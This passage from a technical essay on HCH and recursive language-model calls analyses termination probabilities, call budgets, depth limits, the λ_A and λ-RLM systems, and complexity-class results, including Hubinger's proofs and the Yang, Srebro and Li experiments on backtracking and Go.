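and compute P_1 by putting P_0 into the right-hand side, then P_2 by putting in P_1, and so on. P_1 counts only the runs in which the top node answers directly, and P_2 adds the runs that finish within two levels. Every run that ends appears sooner or later. If the probabilities of all the answers in the limit add up to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the program never returns an answer.

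For a node that always passes its question on, every approximation is zero. The program therefore has only one meaning, that it never answers, whereas the equation for HCH accepts every answer. The same is true of a node that contradicts itself. Adding the rule about least solutions to the definition of HCH would make HCH unique, but would leave some questions without an answer.

In principle, a single model call can also fail to end, because the model may never produce the token that ends its text. If this has a positive probability, the probabilities of all finite replies sum to less than one. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that this probability is zero for many popular families of language models. Programs also usually cap the length of a reply, so the recursion is the greater concern.

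### A call that answers or asks two more questions

A simple example shows how the probability of ending depends on how often the nodes split their questions. A call here means one run of the recursive function, which makes it one node of the tree. Suppose each call answers directly with probability 1 − p and makes two sub-calls with probability p, independently of everything else in the tree. Let t be the probability that a call ends. It ends if it answers directly, or if it makes two sub-calls and both of them end:

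t = (1 − p) + p t²

This equation has two solutions, t = 1 and t = (1 − p)/p, and the smaller one is the probability that the recursion ends. That probability is 1 if p is at most one half, and (1 − p)/p if p is larger. *On the Termination Problem for Probabilistic Higher-Order Recursive Programs* (Kobayashi, Dal Lago and Grellois, 2018) uses the same example, but with p as the probability of answering.

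The average number of calls, E, satisfies E = 1 + 2pE, where the 1 is the call itself and 2p is the average number of sub-calls it makes. When p is below one half, E = 1/(1 − 2p).

| Chance of splitting (p) | Ends within 1 level | Within 3 levels | Within 10 levels | Ever ends | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 97% | 100% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 86% | 100% | Infinite |
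| 0.6 | 40% | 55% | 65% | 67% | Infinite |

If each call makes two sub-calls with probability p and none otherwise, the program is certain to end at p = 0.4, after an average of 5 calls. At p = 0.6 it ends with probability 2/3. The outcome depends on the average number of sub-calls per call, which is 0.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. If this average is above 1, the tree of calls can grow forever. A program that writes five sub-questions whenever it splits must therefore split no more than a fifth of the time to be certain to end.

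In the middle row, the run ends with probability 1, which computer scientists call almost-sure termination, but the average number of calls is infinite because very large trees are not rare enough to keep it finite. Olmedo and colleagues prove that a program with a finite expected running time ends almost surely, and note that the reverse does not hold. Almost-sure termination is also weaker than well-foundedness, which rules out infinite chains of sub-calls. At p = 0.4 such a chain is possible but has probability zero. Hugh cannot rely on chance in this way, because his copies always respond to the same question in the same way.

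At p = 0.6, the completed runs don't reveal that other runs never end. Among completed runs, the top call splits its question 40% of the time (0.6 × (2/3)² ÷ (2/3)), as does every call below it. These runs therefore have the same statistics as runs at p = 0.4, including the average of 5 calls. A developer who records only completed runs and attributes the rest to a slow server could not tell the two programs apart.

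### Programs with many kinds of question

A recursive Markov chain is a more realistic model because it gives each kind of question its own behavior. A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states, and its next move depends only on its current state. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) describes a recursive Markov chain as a collection of Markov chains that can call each other like recursive procedures. One chain might handle questions about cost and another questions about ridership.

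The single equation for t then becomes a system of equations, and the probabilities of ending are again the least solution. *Upper bounds for Newton's method on monotone polynomial systems* (2013) notes that these probabilities are generally irrational, even when every number in the program is a simple fraction. Olmedo and colleagues give an example in which a call stops half the time and otherwise calls itself three times. The whole recursion ends with probability (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. One can still calculate such probabilities as closely as one likes. For a related class of random trees, *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* (2012) gives a fast method.

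An algorithm can also decide whether a recursive Markov chain ends with probability 1. But Kobayashi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this in general once a program's functions can take other functions as inputs. We can still follow more and more of such a program's possible runs and add up the probabilities of those that end. If the program ends with a probability above 0.9, the sum will eventually pass 0.9. But no method can confirm in every case that the probability is 1.

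Passing a function to a function somewhat resembles strong HCH, where one worker can give another a pointer to a third. If the comparison holds, nobody could always tell in advance whether a tree of such workers would end, even if the workers followed simple random rules.

### Why real model calls are different

Real calls don't all split independently with the same probability p, because each call receives a different prompt. This can make a tree more likely to end than the example suggests. Suppose the original question splits with probability 0.9, its sub-questions with probability 0.6, their sub-questions with probability 0.3, and the next level never. The tree always ends within four levels and averages about 6.3 calls, whereas with a constant p of 0.9 it would end only 11% of the time. A good splitting strategy should make splits less likely at each level, since sub-questions ought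 to be easier than the question they came from.

It can also make a tree less likely to end. Suppose the model answers 60% of users' questions directly, but the other 40% are of a difficult kind that it always splits into two more questions of the same kind. The top call splits 40% of the time, as in the first row of the table, but now 40% of runs never end.

Models sometimes write sub-questions that are no easier than the original, and some just repeat it, as in Ought's creatine example. If the program always takes the model's most likely reply, a call that repeats its question will start another call that repeats it too, just as Hugh would.

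The number of sub-calls can also depend on how well a run is going. In the Recursive Language Model experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-8B tended to make more sub-calls in runs that went wrong. Those runs had only one layer of sub-calls, so the sub-calls could not make further calls. In a deeper tree, a call that went wrong could produce confusing sub-questions, and the calls that received them would then be more likely to split them further.

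The eight-line program can also run forever without going any deeper, because one node can keep asking new sub-questions and never write "ANSWER". Some agent software contains loops of this kind. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that searches agents' source code for loops that can keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. It examined 6,549 code repositories and reported 74 cases. The researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

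In bisheng, one of those projects, the program calls a model that can request a web search. As long as the model keeps requesting searches, the program adds each request and a reply to the conversation and calls the model again. The code contains a "break" command, but it exits only an inner loop. The conversation also gets longer each time, so each call takes more computation than the last.

Most popular frameworks for building agents already provide limits, such as LangChain's maximum number of iterations and the OpenAI Agents SDK's maximum number of turns. According to Hou and colleagues, developers leave these limits out, set them badly, or put them around the wrong part of the program. The study identifies code that could run forever but doesn't measure how often it does, and it can't count the loops that the tool missed. Still, it is good evidence that developers should not rely on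 the model alone to decide when to stop.

### Budgets and depth limits

Ought proposed giving each worker a budget of calls. A worker who asks a sub-question decides how much of the remaining budget the sub-question may use. The reply includes the number of calls actually used, which the worker subtracts from the remaining budget. Ought took this method from a program Christiano wrote.

Suppose Hugh has 20 calls for the transit question. His own work uses one, which leaves 19, and he allows up to 12 for the question about cost. The copy who answers it uses one call himself and three on construction, maintenance and hidden costs. He reports using 4, so Hugh has 15 left. The questions about usefulness and risk take one call each, and Hugh finishes with 13 left.

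With a fixed budget of calls, the recursion always ends. A sub-question always receives less budget than its parent had, because the parent has already spent a call. Each task is in effect a question together with a budget, and the budget shrinks even if the question does not. The sub-questions are therefore well-founded, and HCH with a fixed budget has exactly one solution.

That solution may depend on the budget in unhelpful ways. If Hugh passes every question on, the last copy has no calls left and has to answer alone, so the whole tree returns one unaided opinion. If he always contradicts his copy, the verdict depends on whether the budget is odd or even. Ought wanted a guarantee that for any task, and any quality of answer the system could achieve, some finite amount of work would be enough. A budget lets us state that goal precisely, but Hugh still needs a strategy that uses extra calls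 well.

A depth limit is simpler. The program counts the levels and stops nodes at the last level from sending questions. cousin_it proposed ten levels with ten questions each, and Ought's recipe and Recursive Language Models also limit depth. A budget limits both the depth and the width of the tree, but a depth limit alone doesn't control the amount of work, because a node can send many questions. A root that sends one question for each of 5,000 letters makes 5,000 sub-calls, and if each of those did the same, there would be 25 million more.

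A budget also allows one long chain of sub-questions where the problem requires it, while a depth limit cuts off every branch at the same level. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a constant depth limit makes recursive models much less powerful.

### Bounded loops in λ_A

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, builds the limit into a programming language. λ_A extends the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language in which everything is a function, with model calls, tools and memory. It has no unlimited recursion. A programmer writes fix_n, where n is the number of times the program may call itself:

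1. The program runs its body once, with the current text as input.
2. If the body calls the program again, that call uses fix_(n−1).
3. fix_0 returns its input unchanged.

Liu proves that fix_n ends after at most n rounds if every call to a model or tool ends. The paper also derives a cost limit. With 20 rounds and a model that costs one cent per call, a run costs at most 20 cents.

The proof assumes that the body calls the program at most once per round. This is true of an ordinary agent, which thinks, uses a tool, reads the result and starts again, but not of HCH. The printed typing rules don't prevent a body from making two calls. Such a program would still end, but fix_n would limit only the depth of its calls, not the total number of rounds. With n = 20, it could take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 rounds and cost over $10,000.

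Liu also distinguishes a clean end from a forced one. Many agents have a tool called "terminate", which returns the current text and stops. If a developer forgets it, the agent cannot stop early and always uses all its rounds. Liu wrote a checker that warns about this and other mistakes, and it flagged 94.1% of 835 agent configurations from GitHub as incomplete. That figure overstates the problem, because many developers put part of the setup in separate Python code. About 54% of the checker's warnings were correct when it read only the configuration files, and 96% to 100% were correct when it also read the Python code.

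Under the formal rule for fix_0, an agent that runs out of rounds returns whatever text it had reached, and the next step in the program receives that text as an ordinary string. This is a weakness because nothing in the string shows that the agent hadn't finished.

### Shrinking the input at every call

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, make each sub-task smaller than its parent, much as Kennaway suggested. Their system, λ-RLM, is a version of the Recursive Language Model in which the model does not write the program that splits the task. It works as follows:

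1. The model sees the first 500 characters of the input and its length, and chooses a type of task from a fixed menu, such as searching, classifying or summarizing.
2. If the input fits into one model call, the model answers directly.
3. Otherwise, ordinary code chooses the number of pieces k and the largest piece τ that the model should read at once.
4. The code cuts the input into k pieces, cuts each of those into k pieces, and continues until every piece is no longer than τ.
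5. The model processes each of these final pieces, and the code combines the results according to a rule for that type of task.

For an input of n tokens, the number of levels is

d = ⌈log_k(n / τ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take an input of 128,000 tokens, a model that can read 32,000, and final pieces of 8,000. Cutting in half each time gives pieces of 64,000, 32,000, 16,000 and 8,000 tokens. The depth is log₂ 16 = 4, and there are 2⁴ = 16 calls on final pieces, plus one to identify the task. Since every piece is shorter than the one it came from, the process must end.

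The paper gives k^d + 1 as the exact number of calls, but this holds only if the code processes every piece and combines the results without the model. Some types of task discard irrelevant pieces first, which reduces the number of calls. Summaries use the model to combine results, which could add as many as 15 calls in this example.

Roy and colleagues tested nine models on four tasks. λ-RLM was more accurate than the ordinary Recursive Language Model in 29 of the 36 comparisons and faster in all of them. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for four of the models.

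| Model | Alone | Recursive Language Model | λ-RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 13.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 36.1 | 49.9 |
| Codestral-22B | 14.6 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 27.2 | 55.3 | 57.9 |

Small models gained the most, probably because they are bad at writing the code that an ordinary Recursive Language Model needs. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own code for OOLONG, its score fell from 48.3% to 24.1% and its average time rose from 62 to 242 seconds. λ-RLM won all 12 comparisons for the weakest models, but only 6 of 12 for the strongest.

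The exact scores deserve caution for two reasons. First, Llama-3.1-405B alone scored 35.2% on a search for a phrase hidden in a long text, while both models in Wang's tests scored 100% on the same kind of search. Second, the printed algorithm sends any input that fits into one call straight to the model. Five of the nine models can read 128,000 tokens, enough for the inputs in three of the four tasks, so on those tasks λ-RLM should have scored about the same as these models alone. It scored much higher, so the tests presumably used a lower threshold for splitting.

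λ-RLM gives up the choice of sub-questions. The model picks one item from a menu, and after that it gets the same kind of job on every piece. Four of the seven losses were on CodeQA, the questions about large collections of code. There, strong models that wrote their own programs could divide the code by function or by file, or go back and read a section again. A fixed rule cuts wherever the length requires.

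Length is also a poor measure of difficulty for most of the questions that interested Christiano. "Which transit design is better?" is five words, so λ-RLM would pass it straight to the model. Its sub-questions, such as "What would each design cost to build and maintain?", are longer. Guaranteeing that HCH ends by this method would require a measure of difficulty that is lower for each sub-question than for the question it came from, and nobody has such a measure for open-ended questions.

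### Recursion at depth 2

Wang's reproduction of Recursive Language Models tested trees that have a strict depth limit but whose nodes choose their own steps. At depth 2, the sub-calls could make calls of their own. The tests used 20 hidden-phrase searches and 20 OOLONG questions on texts of up to about 65,000 tokens.

These are the results for the search:

| Setting | DeepSeek v3.2, accuracy | DeepSeek v3.2, average time | Kimi K2, accuracy |
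|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 3.6 s | 100% |
| Depth 1 | 85% | 89.3 s | 90% |
| Depth 2 | 70% | 344.5 s | 90% |

DeepSeek's drop from 20 correct answers to 14 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop from 17 to 14 could be. Kimi's average time reached 545.5 seconds per question at depth 2.

Wang read the logs and described three kinds of failure. In one, the model answered from memory instead of searching the text, as DeepSeek did with the magic numbers. In another, the model returned material from its workspace as its final answer. Kimi spent 1,224 seconds on one OOLONG question at depth 1, found a count of 5, and then returned the line of Python that would print the count. The scoring program expected "Answer: 5" and marked the response wrong.

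The remaining kind was repeated checking. DeepSeek was asked at depth 2 whether one label was more common than another, and it took 741.5 seconds to label each entry, count the labels and compare the totals. According to Wang, it kept making new calls to verify answers it already had. It wrote only 11,715 tokens in that time, so most of the delay seems to have come from waiting for one call after another. Wang concludes that the framework needs a better way to stop.

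DeepSeek's average token use on the search fell from about 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, while the time almost quadrupled. A token limit would not have prevented this slowdown, but a limit on calls or total time might have.

### Ending with a right answer

All of Wang's runs ended, but many gave a wrong answer. The λ-RLM paper has one theorem on whether the recursion ends and another on accuracy. If every final piece must be right, the chance of an error grows with the number of pieces, just as it grows with the number of nodes in a tree. The paper claims that accuracy still declines fairly slowly, as a power of the input's length. This does not follow from its formula, in which doubling the input doubles the number of pieces and squares the chance that all of them are right. The decline disappears only for questions that depend on a single piece.

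The earlier example can include accuracy too. Suppose a direct answer is right 95% of the time, and a call that splits its question is right only if both replies are right. The probability x of ending with a right answer is then the least solution of

x = 0.95(1 − p) + p x²

For the last column of the table, the program stops at ten levels. A call at the last level that would have split its question must answer it directly, and is then right half the time.

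| Outcome | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.6, ten levels at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a right answer | 88% | 59% | 59% |
| Ends with a wrong answer | 12% | 8% | 41% |
| Never ends | 0% | 33% | 0% |

With the limit, every run ends, and the average number of calls is about 26. But almost all the runs that would never have ended without it now give wrong answers, and two in five of all answers are wrong. These failures were easier for a user to notice without the limit, because no answer came.

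A program can avoid some of this if each node reports when it runs out of calls, as Vaniver suggested Hugh should do when he is stuck. The parent could then split the question differently, give the sub-question a larger budget, or pass the report on. In this example, about 35% of runs would come with such a warning, and at least 88% of the other 65% would be right.

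## What trees of small calls can compute

A limit on depth makes a tree of calls end, but it also restricts which problems the tree can solve. Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs for them, which gives a way to measure that restriction. Four classes of yes-or-no problems matter here. In each case, n is the length of the input:

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³.
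- **PSPACE** contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP** contains those it can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps may be 2 raised to a power of n.
- **R** contains the decidable problems, which some program always answers correctly in the end, with no limit on time or memory.

Each class includes the ones above it. EXP is provably larger than P, and R is provably larger than EXP. Most researchers expect EXP to be larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

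### A human who can solve anything in P

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used these classes to compare HCH with other proposals. He replaced the human H with a program that can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. He assumed that the model M is perfectly trained, so M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q, which is the equation for HCH. Consulting M takes H almost no time, however much work M does.

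HCH reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, H has some strategy that makes M's answers always right. H must know that M is perfectly trained but need not be able to check its answers. By this standard, a model that imitates an unaided human reaches only P.

In the proofs, H and the copies simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state, based on the current state and the symbol under the head.

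Hubinger first proved that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE. In the proof, each question contains a Turing machine's state and its whole tape. H carries out one step, sends the updated state and tape to M as a new question, and repeats M's reply as its own. The copy of H that sees the machine stop reports the result, which is passed back up the chain. Every copy has to read the whole tape, so this works only for machines that use a polynomial amount of tape.

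A commenter then pointed out that nobody needs to read the whole tape. H can ask what one cell contains at one moment, and the answer depends on only a few cells a moment earlier. Hubinger already had a similar argument in draft, and published a proof on 22 July 2020 that weak HCH reaches EXP. Suppose the machine stops within T steps. H's strategy is as follows:

1. **Asked the original question,** H asks for the machine's state at step T and reports whether it is an accepting one. (A machine that stops early stays in its final state.)
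2. **Asked for the state at step i,** H asks for the state and the symbol under the head at step i − 1, and for the symbols in the cells on either side. The table of rules then gives the new state and the direction of the move, so H also knows which symbol is now under the head.
3. **Asked for the cell j places from the head at step i,** H asks for the state at step i − 1 and works out where that cell was before the head moved. If it was under the head, it now holds whatever the machine just wrote. Otherwise, H asks what it held at step i − 1.
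4. **Asked about step 0,** H reads the answer off the input.

(Hubinger's printed proofs start with a blank tape, which leaves out the input, but the last rule repairs this.)

Each question is about an earlier step than the question it came from, so the recursion ends. The questions also stay short, because step numbers have few digits compared with the number of steps. A machine that runs for a million steps needs step numbers of only seven digits, and a number as large as 2 to the power n³ has about n³ binary digits, which H can read in polynomial time.

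Finding the state at step 10 takes a tree of up to 13,859 nodes, and each further step multiplies that by about 2.4, so step 1,000 could take about 10^383. Most of these nodes are repeats. Only 121 different questions can come up in reaching step 10, and about a million in reaching step 1,000. A program that stored its answers could therefore do the computation, but the definition of HCH doesn't penalize repetition, so HCH doesn't need to store answers.

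Pointers let strong HCH solve every problem in R, not only those in PSPACE. The PSPACE proof needed a short tape because each copy of H had to read all of it. In strong HCH, H can instead receive one pointer to the tape on the left of the head and another to the tape on the right. Opening a pointer reveals the nearest cell and a pointer to the rest. Each step then takes the same effort however long the tape is, so a chain of copies can simulate any Turing machine that eventually halts.

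### Models that call themselves

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), Chenxiao Yang, Nathan Srebro and Zhiyuan Li proved closely related results about language models. Their recursive model can open a new context containing only a sub-question, work there, and return only the answer to the context that opened it. Contexts waiting for an answer stay in external storage, so the total text can be huge while the active context, the text the model can see during one call, stays small.

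Let S(n) be the largest active context allowed for inputs of length n. It must be at least n, because in these proofs every call can see the whole input. Up to constant factors, the results are:

| Depth of recursion | What the model can solve | If S(n) is polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion | Anything that takes S(n) steps, and nothing that needs much more than S(n)² | P |
| Constant | Anything that takes S(n) memory | PSPACE |
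| Unlimited | Anything that takes 2^O(S(n)) steps | EXP |

O(S(n)) means at most a constant multiple of S(n). The last row means that, to follow a machine for T steps, a call needs room for the input plus a number of tokens proportional to log T. Doubling T therefore adds only a few tokens to the active context, but roughly doubles the room needed by a model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence.

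The middle row also describes summarization, in which a model regularly replaces its earlier text with a summary. The paper proves that no other way of managing a single sequence does better. In this respect, a model with a fixed number of levels gains nothing over a good summarizer, so the extra power comes entirely from depth.

The 2026 proof for unlimited depth uses functions that return the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of a given cell at time t. Each function makes recursive calls for values at time t − 1. Hubinger's proof for weak HCH uses the same idea, with the small difference that it counts cells from the head rather than from a fixed point on the tape. The result for constant depth also resembles Hubinger's PSPACE proof, since both pass the complete state of the work from one call to the next. Yang, Srebro and Li do not make this comparison or cite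 the work on HCH. They trace their approach to classical theory, especially Walter Savitch's 1977 study of Turing machines that can call subroutines. Their main addition is a proof that a transformer of fixed size can carry out the work inside each call.

They give a second proof, based on a 1981 theorem about alternating machines. Each node in that proof splits its question into two sub-questions and combines the answers with "and" or "or". Games have a similar structure, since a player can win if some move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and loses if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. This looks more like ordinary problem-solving than asking about single cells of a tape does.

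### Whether a cleverer program around the model would help

Cascades surround the model with a program that can parse replies, call tools, run a verifier and decide when to start another call. Yang, Srebro and Li prove that none of this enlarges the class of solvable problems. If no running call stores more than L symbols and the tools stay within similar limits, the whole system can solve only problems that take 2^O(L) steps. A better program may still save a lot of money or avoid many mistakes.

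The same reasoning suggests an upper bound of EXP for weak HCH, whereas Hubinger's results give only a lower bound for HCH. If one polynomial bounds the length of every question in the tree, there are only exponentially many possible questions, and a computer could fill in a table of all their answers in exponential time. Weak HCH and recursive models with polynomial contexts would then have the same power, as long as the recursion ends.

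This bound does not apply to strong HCH, because a pointer gives a worker access to text that the worker does not store. It also does not apply to an ordinary cascade, because the controller is a Python program, which can solve any problem in R without calling a model, given enough time and memory. The theorem applies to cascades only if the program keeps its own variables small.

The 2026 paper counts the Recursive Language Models of Zhang and colleagues among the shallow systems that are no more powerful than summarization, because by default their sub-calls cannot make further calls. That describes the calls fairly, but the root's Python session can store much more than the theorem allows a running call to store.

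### Teaching a model to backtrack

The theorems show that suitable weights exist. Yang, Srebro and Li ran two experiments to test whether training can find them. The first used SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. The conditions were written as short stories, such as one in which five scientists decide whether to join a project, subject to rules like "either Alice joins or Carol joins".

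They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on records of a standard backtracking algorithm. In the story about the scientists, the top call passes the assumption that Alice joins to a new call, which finds that the conditions conflict and returns "No". The top call then tries the assumption that Alice does not join, which also fails, so the puzzle has no solution. Each call receives the whole puzzle and its own assumptions.

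The training puzzles had at most 30 conditions. The hard test puzzles had 31 to 50. Guessing would score 50%.

| Puzzles | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | LLaMA3.3-70B | DeepSeek-Distill-14B | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.9% | 88.0% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 98% |
| Medium | 55.2% | 64.8% | 58.1% | 55.2% | 95% |
| Hard | 48.8% | 51.4% | 52.9% | 46.4% | 64% |

The recursive model did much better on the medium puzzles, but it had also trained on this kind of puzzle, while the others were only prompted, and none of them was a leading model by 2026. The paper has no result for the same small model trained on the same puzzles without recursion, so the benefit of recursion can't be separated from the benefit of training. On the hard puzzles, 64 right answers out of 100 is clearly better than guessing but far from mastery of the algorithm.

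### Go on a small board

The second experiment is a fairer test because all three methods used the same model architecture, with about 3.2 million parameters, and learned from the same solutions. The task was to decide whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. A solver solved each position exactly and wrote a proof. For a win, the proof gives one move that leaves the opponent in a losing position. For a loss, it shows that every legal move leaves the opponent in a winning position.

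The chain-of-thought model wrote the whole proof as one text. PENCIL, a summarizing method, erased finished parts and kept their results. The recursive model examined each position in its own context and returned only "win" or "lose".

| Measure | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof right, usual lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole proof right, longer proofs | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
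| Final answer right, usual lengths | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Final answer right and proof valid, usual lengths | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Largest active context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The first two rows require every token to match the solver's proof. The fourth accepts any proof that follows the rules of the game and ends with the right answer. All three models nearly always named the winner, but the chain-of-thought model quite often did so without a valid proof. A model can learn shortcuts when there are only two possible answers and the board is tiny.

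For the row with longer proofs, the models were trained on the 80,000 shortest proofs and tested on positions from the 20,000 longest. The recursive versions of the test proofs averaged 316 calls, compared with about 35 in training. If calls fail independently, a score of 38.5% over 316 calls means about one call in 330 goes wrong. The model had learned each step very well, and the length of the proofs caused most of the failures.

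Go suits the theory because, when played on boards of arbitrary size, it is among the hardest problems in EXP. But the experiment used a 4 × 4 board, which has a fixed number of positions, so it cannot confirm the theorem about unlimited depth. The experiment is still good evidence that small, separate contexts make a recursive procedure easier to learn.

### Why hiding the rest of the problem can help

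A smaller active context saves computation, and the Go results suggest it also changes what a model learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, which Yang, Li and Srebro published with David McAllester in September 2026, isolates that effect. The task is to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each stage. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is cut to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

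Two copies of one small transformer were trained on the same worked solutions. One was given the full text so far, and the other only the part for the current sub-question. With enough examples, both were almost perfect on new expressions of the usual length. The paper's explanation is that a model given the full text can learn to pick out the relevant part with only slightly more machinery.

They separated on longer solutions. The training solutions had at most 595 tokens.

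| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit at random would be right 10% of the time, so the chain-of-thought model was effectively guessing once the solutions were three times as long. The recursive model's accuracy fell only at the longest lengths, where some of the sub-questions also needed more text than any in training.

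To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned instead, the researchers planted false clues in the training data. In one test, an intermediate result deep in the solution always equaled the final answer during training. When the researchers broke this link, the chain-of-thought model copied the intermediate result 92.7% of the time and was right in only 7.0% of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to that result when it wrote the answer, was right in 87.3%. In another test, the clue was whether the answer fell at an odd or even position in the text. The chain-of-thought model was right in 9.7% of cases and the recursive model in 99.7%.

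The paper also proves a general version of this. Suppose training favors the simplest rule that fits the data, and some rule that uses the full text is simpler than every rule that uses only the current sub-question. A model that learns the simpler rule will then answer some sub-question correctly in its original context but incorrectly when it appears alone. A model that receives only the sub-question gives the same answer wherever it appears, so it cannot fail this way. But the guarantee covers only sub-questions that occurred in training.

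HCH isolates its nodes in the same way, since a copy of Hugh who estimates maintenance costs sees only that question. The benefit depends on the question containing everything needed to answer it. The researchers built their expressions so that this was always true, but the right maintenance budget for a tram line may depend on the ridership forecast in another branch. Hiding that forecast would then remove useful information along with any misleading clues.

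### From some answerer to a particular one

All of these theorems imply that, for each problem in a class, some answerer would succeed. The Turing machine's rule table is part of H's strategy in Hubinger's proofs and part of the model's weights in the proofs about recursive models. A different problem needs a different table, which somebody must already know. The theorems don't imply that Hugh, or a pretrained model, would discover how to split a problem that nobody has solved.

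The three experiments leave the same gap, because in each one the models learned to imitate an existing program that chose the sub-questions. No such program exists for comparing two transit designs.

Several commenters on Hubinger's post doubted that P is a good stand-in for human ability. One observed that people can solve small instances of SAT, which is probably outside P, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, while a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. Another commenter noted that a problem can be in P even if nobody knows how to solve it. For example, a program that already contains a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can print it in constant time, but nobody knew how to write that program before 1994.

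Yang, Srebro and Li calculate that their construction can take about 4^T calls to follow T steps. Because T can be exponential in the size of the context, the number of calls can be doubly exponential. Storing earlier answers would reduce this to a single exponential, but the basic recursive model doesn't store them, and even an exponential number of calls is impractical for all but small inputs.

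One commenter used this result to question the arguments that HCH is safe. Those arguments are about a perfectly trained HCH, which would solve problems outside P at scale. The commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that does this, so the arguments don't show that whatever developers actually build is safe. Another reader noted that this reasoning assumes PSPACE is larger than P, which remains unproved. The later proof removes the need for that assumption by showing that weak HCH reaches EXP, which is known to be larger than P.

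A defender of the theorems replied that they are analogies that show how a scheme could extend a human's abilities under ideal conditions. Similarly, a proof that a learning algorithm would eventually find the best policy makes the algorithm more trustworthy, even though real training always stops before that point. The same commenter found the proofs for HCH less convincing than the earlier one for debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The debate proof relies on narrowing a disagreement to one point, which is also how real debates are supposed to work, whereas nobody expects HCH to simulate a Turing machine.

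Hubinger agreed that arguments about perfectly trained models do not automatically apply to real ones, but did not think this counted against the proposals. Hubinger thought it meant researchers need guarantees that hold even when training is imperfect. This seems right, but it accepts the objection's main point, because the complexity proofs assume perfect answers at every node and so provide no such guarantee. In the simulated machine, one wrong reply about one cell can reverse the final verdict.

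Later theoretical work has started to relax that assumption. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* supposes the human is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. It proposes a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true, while Bob tries to refute her and may tamper with some of the answers the debate relies on, so Alice's case presumably has to hold up even if a few answers are wrong. However, ε is an average over a fixed set of questions, and a tree that chooses its own sub-questions might ask mostly the ones the human gets wrong.
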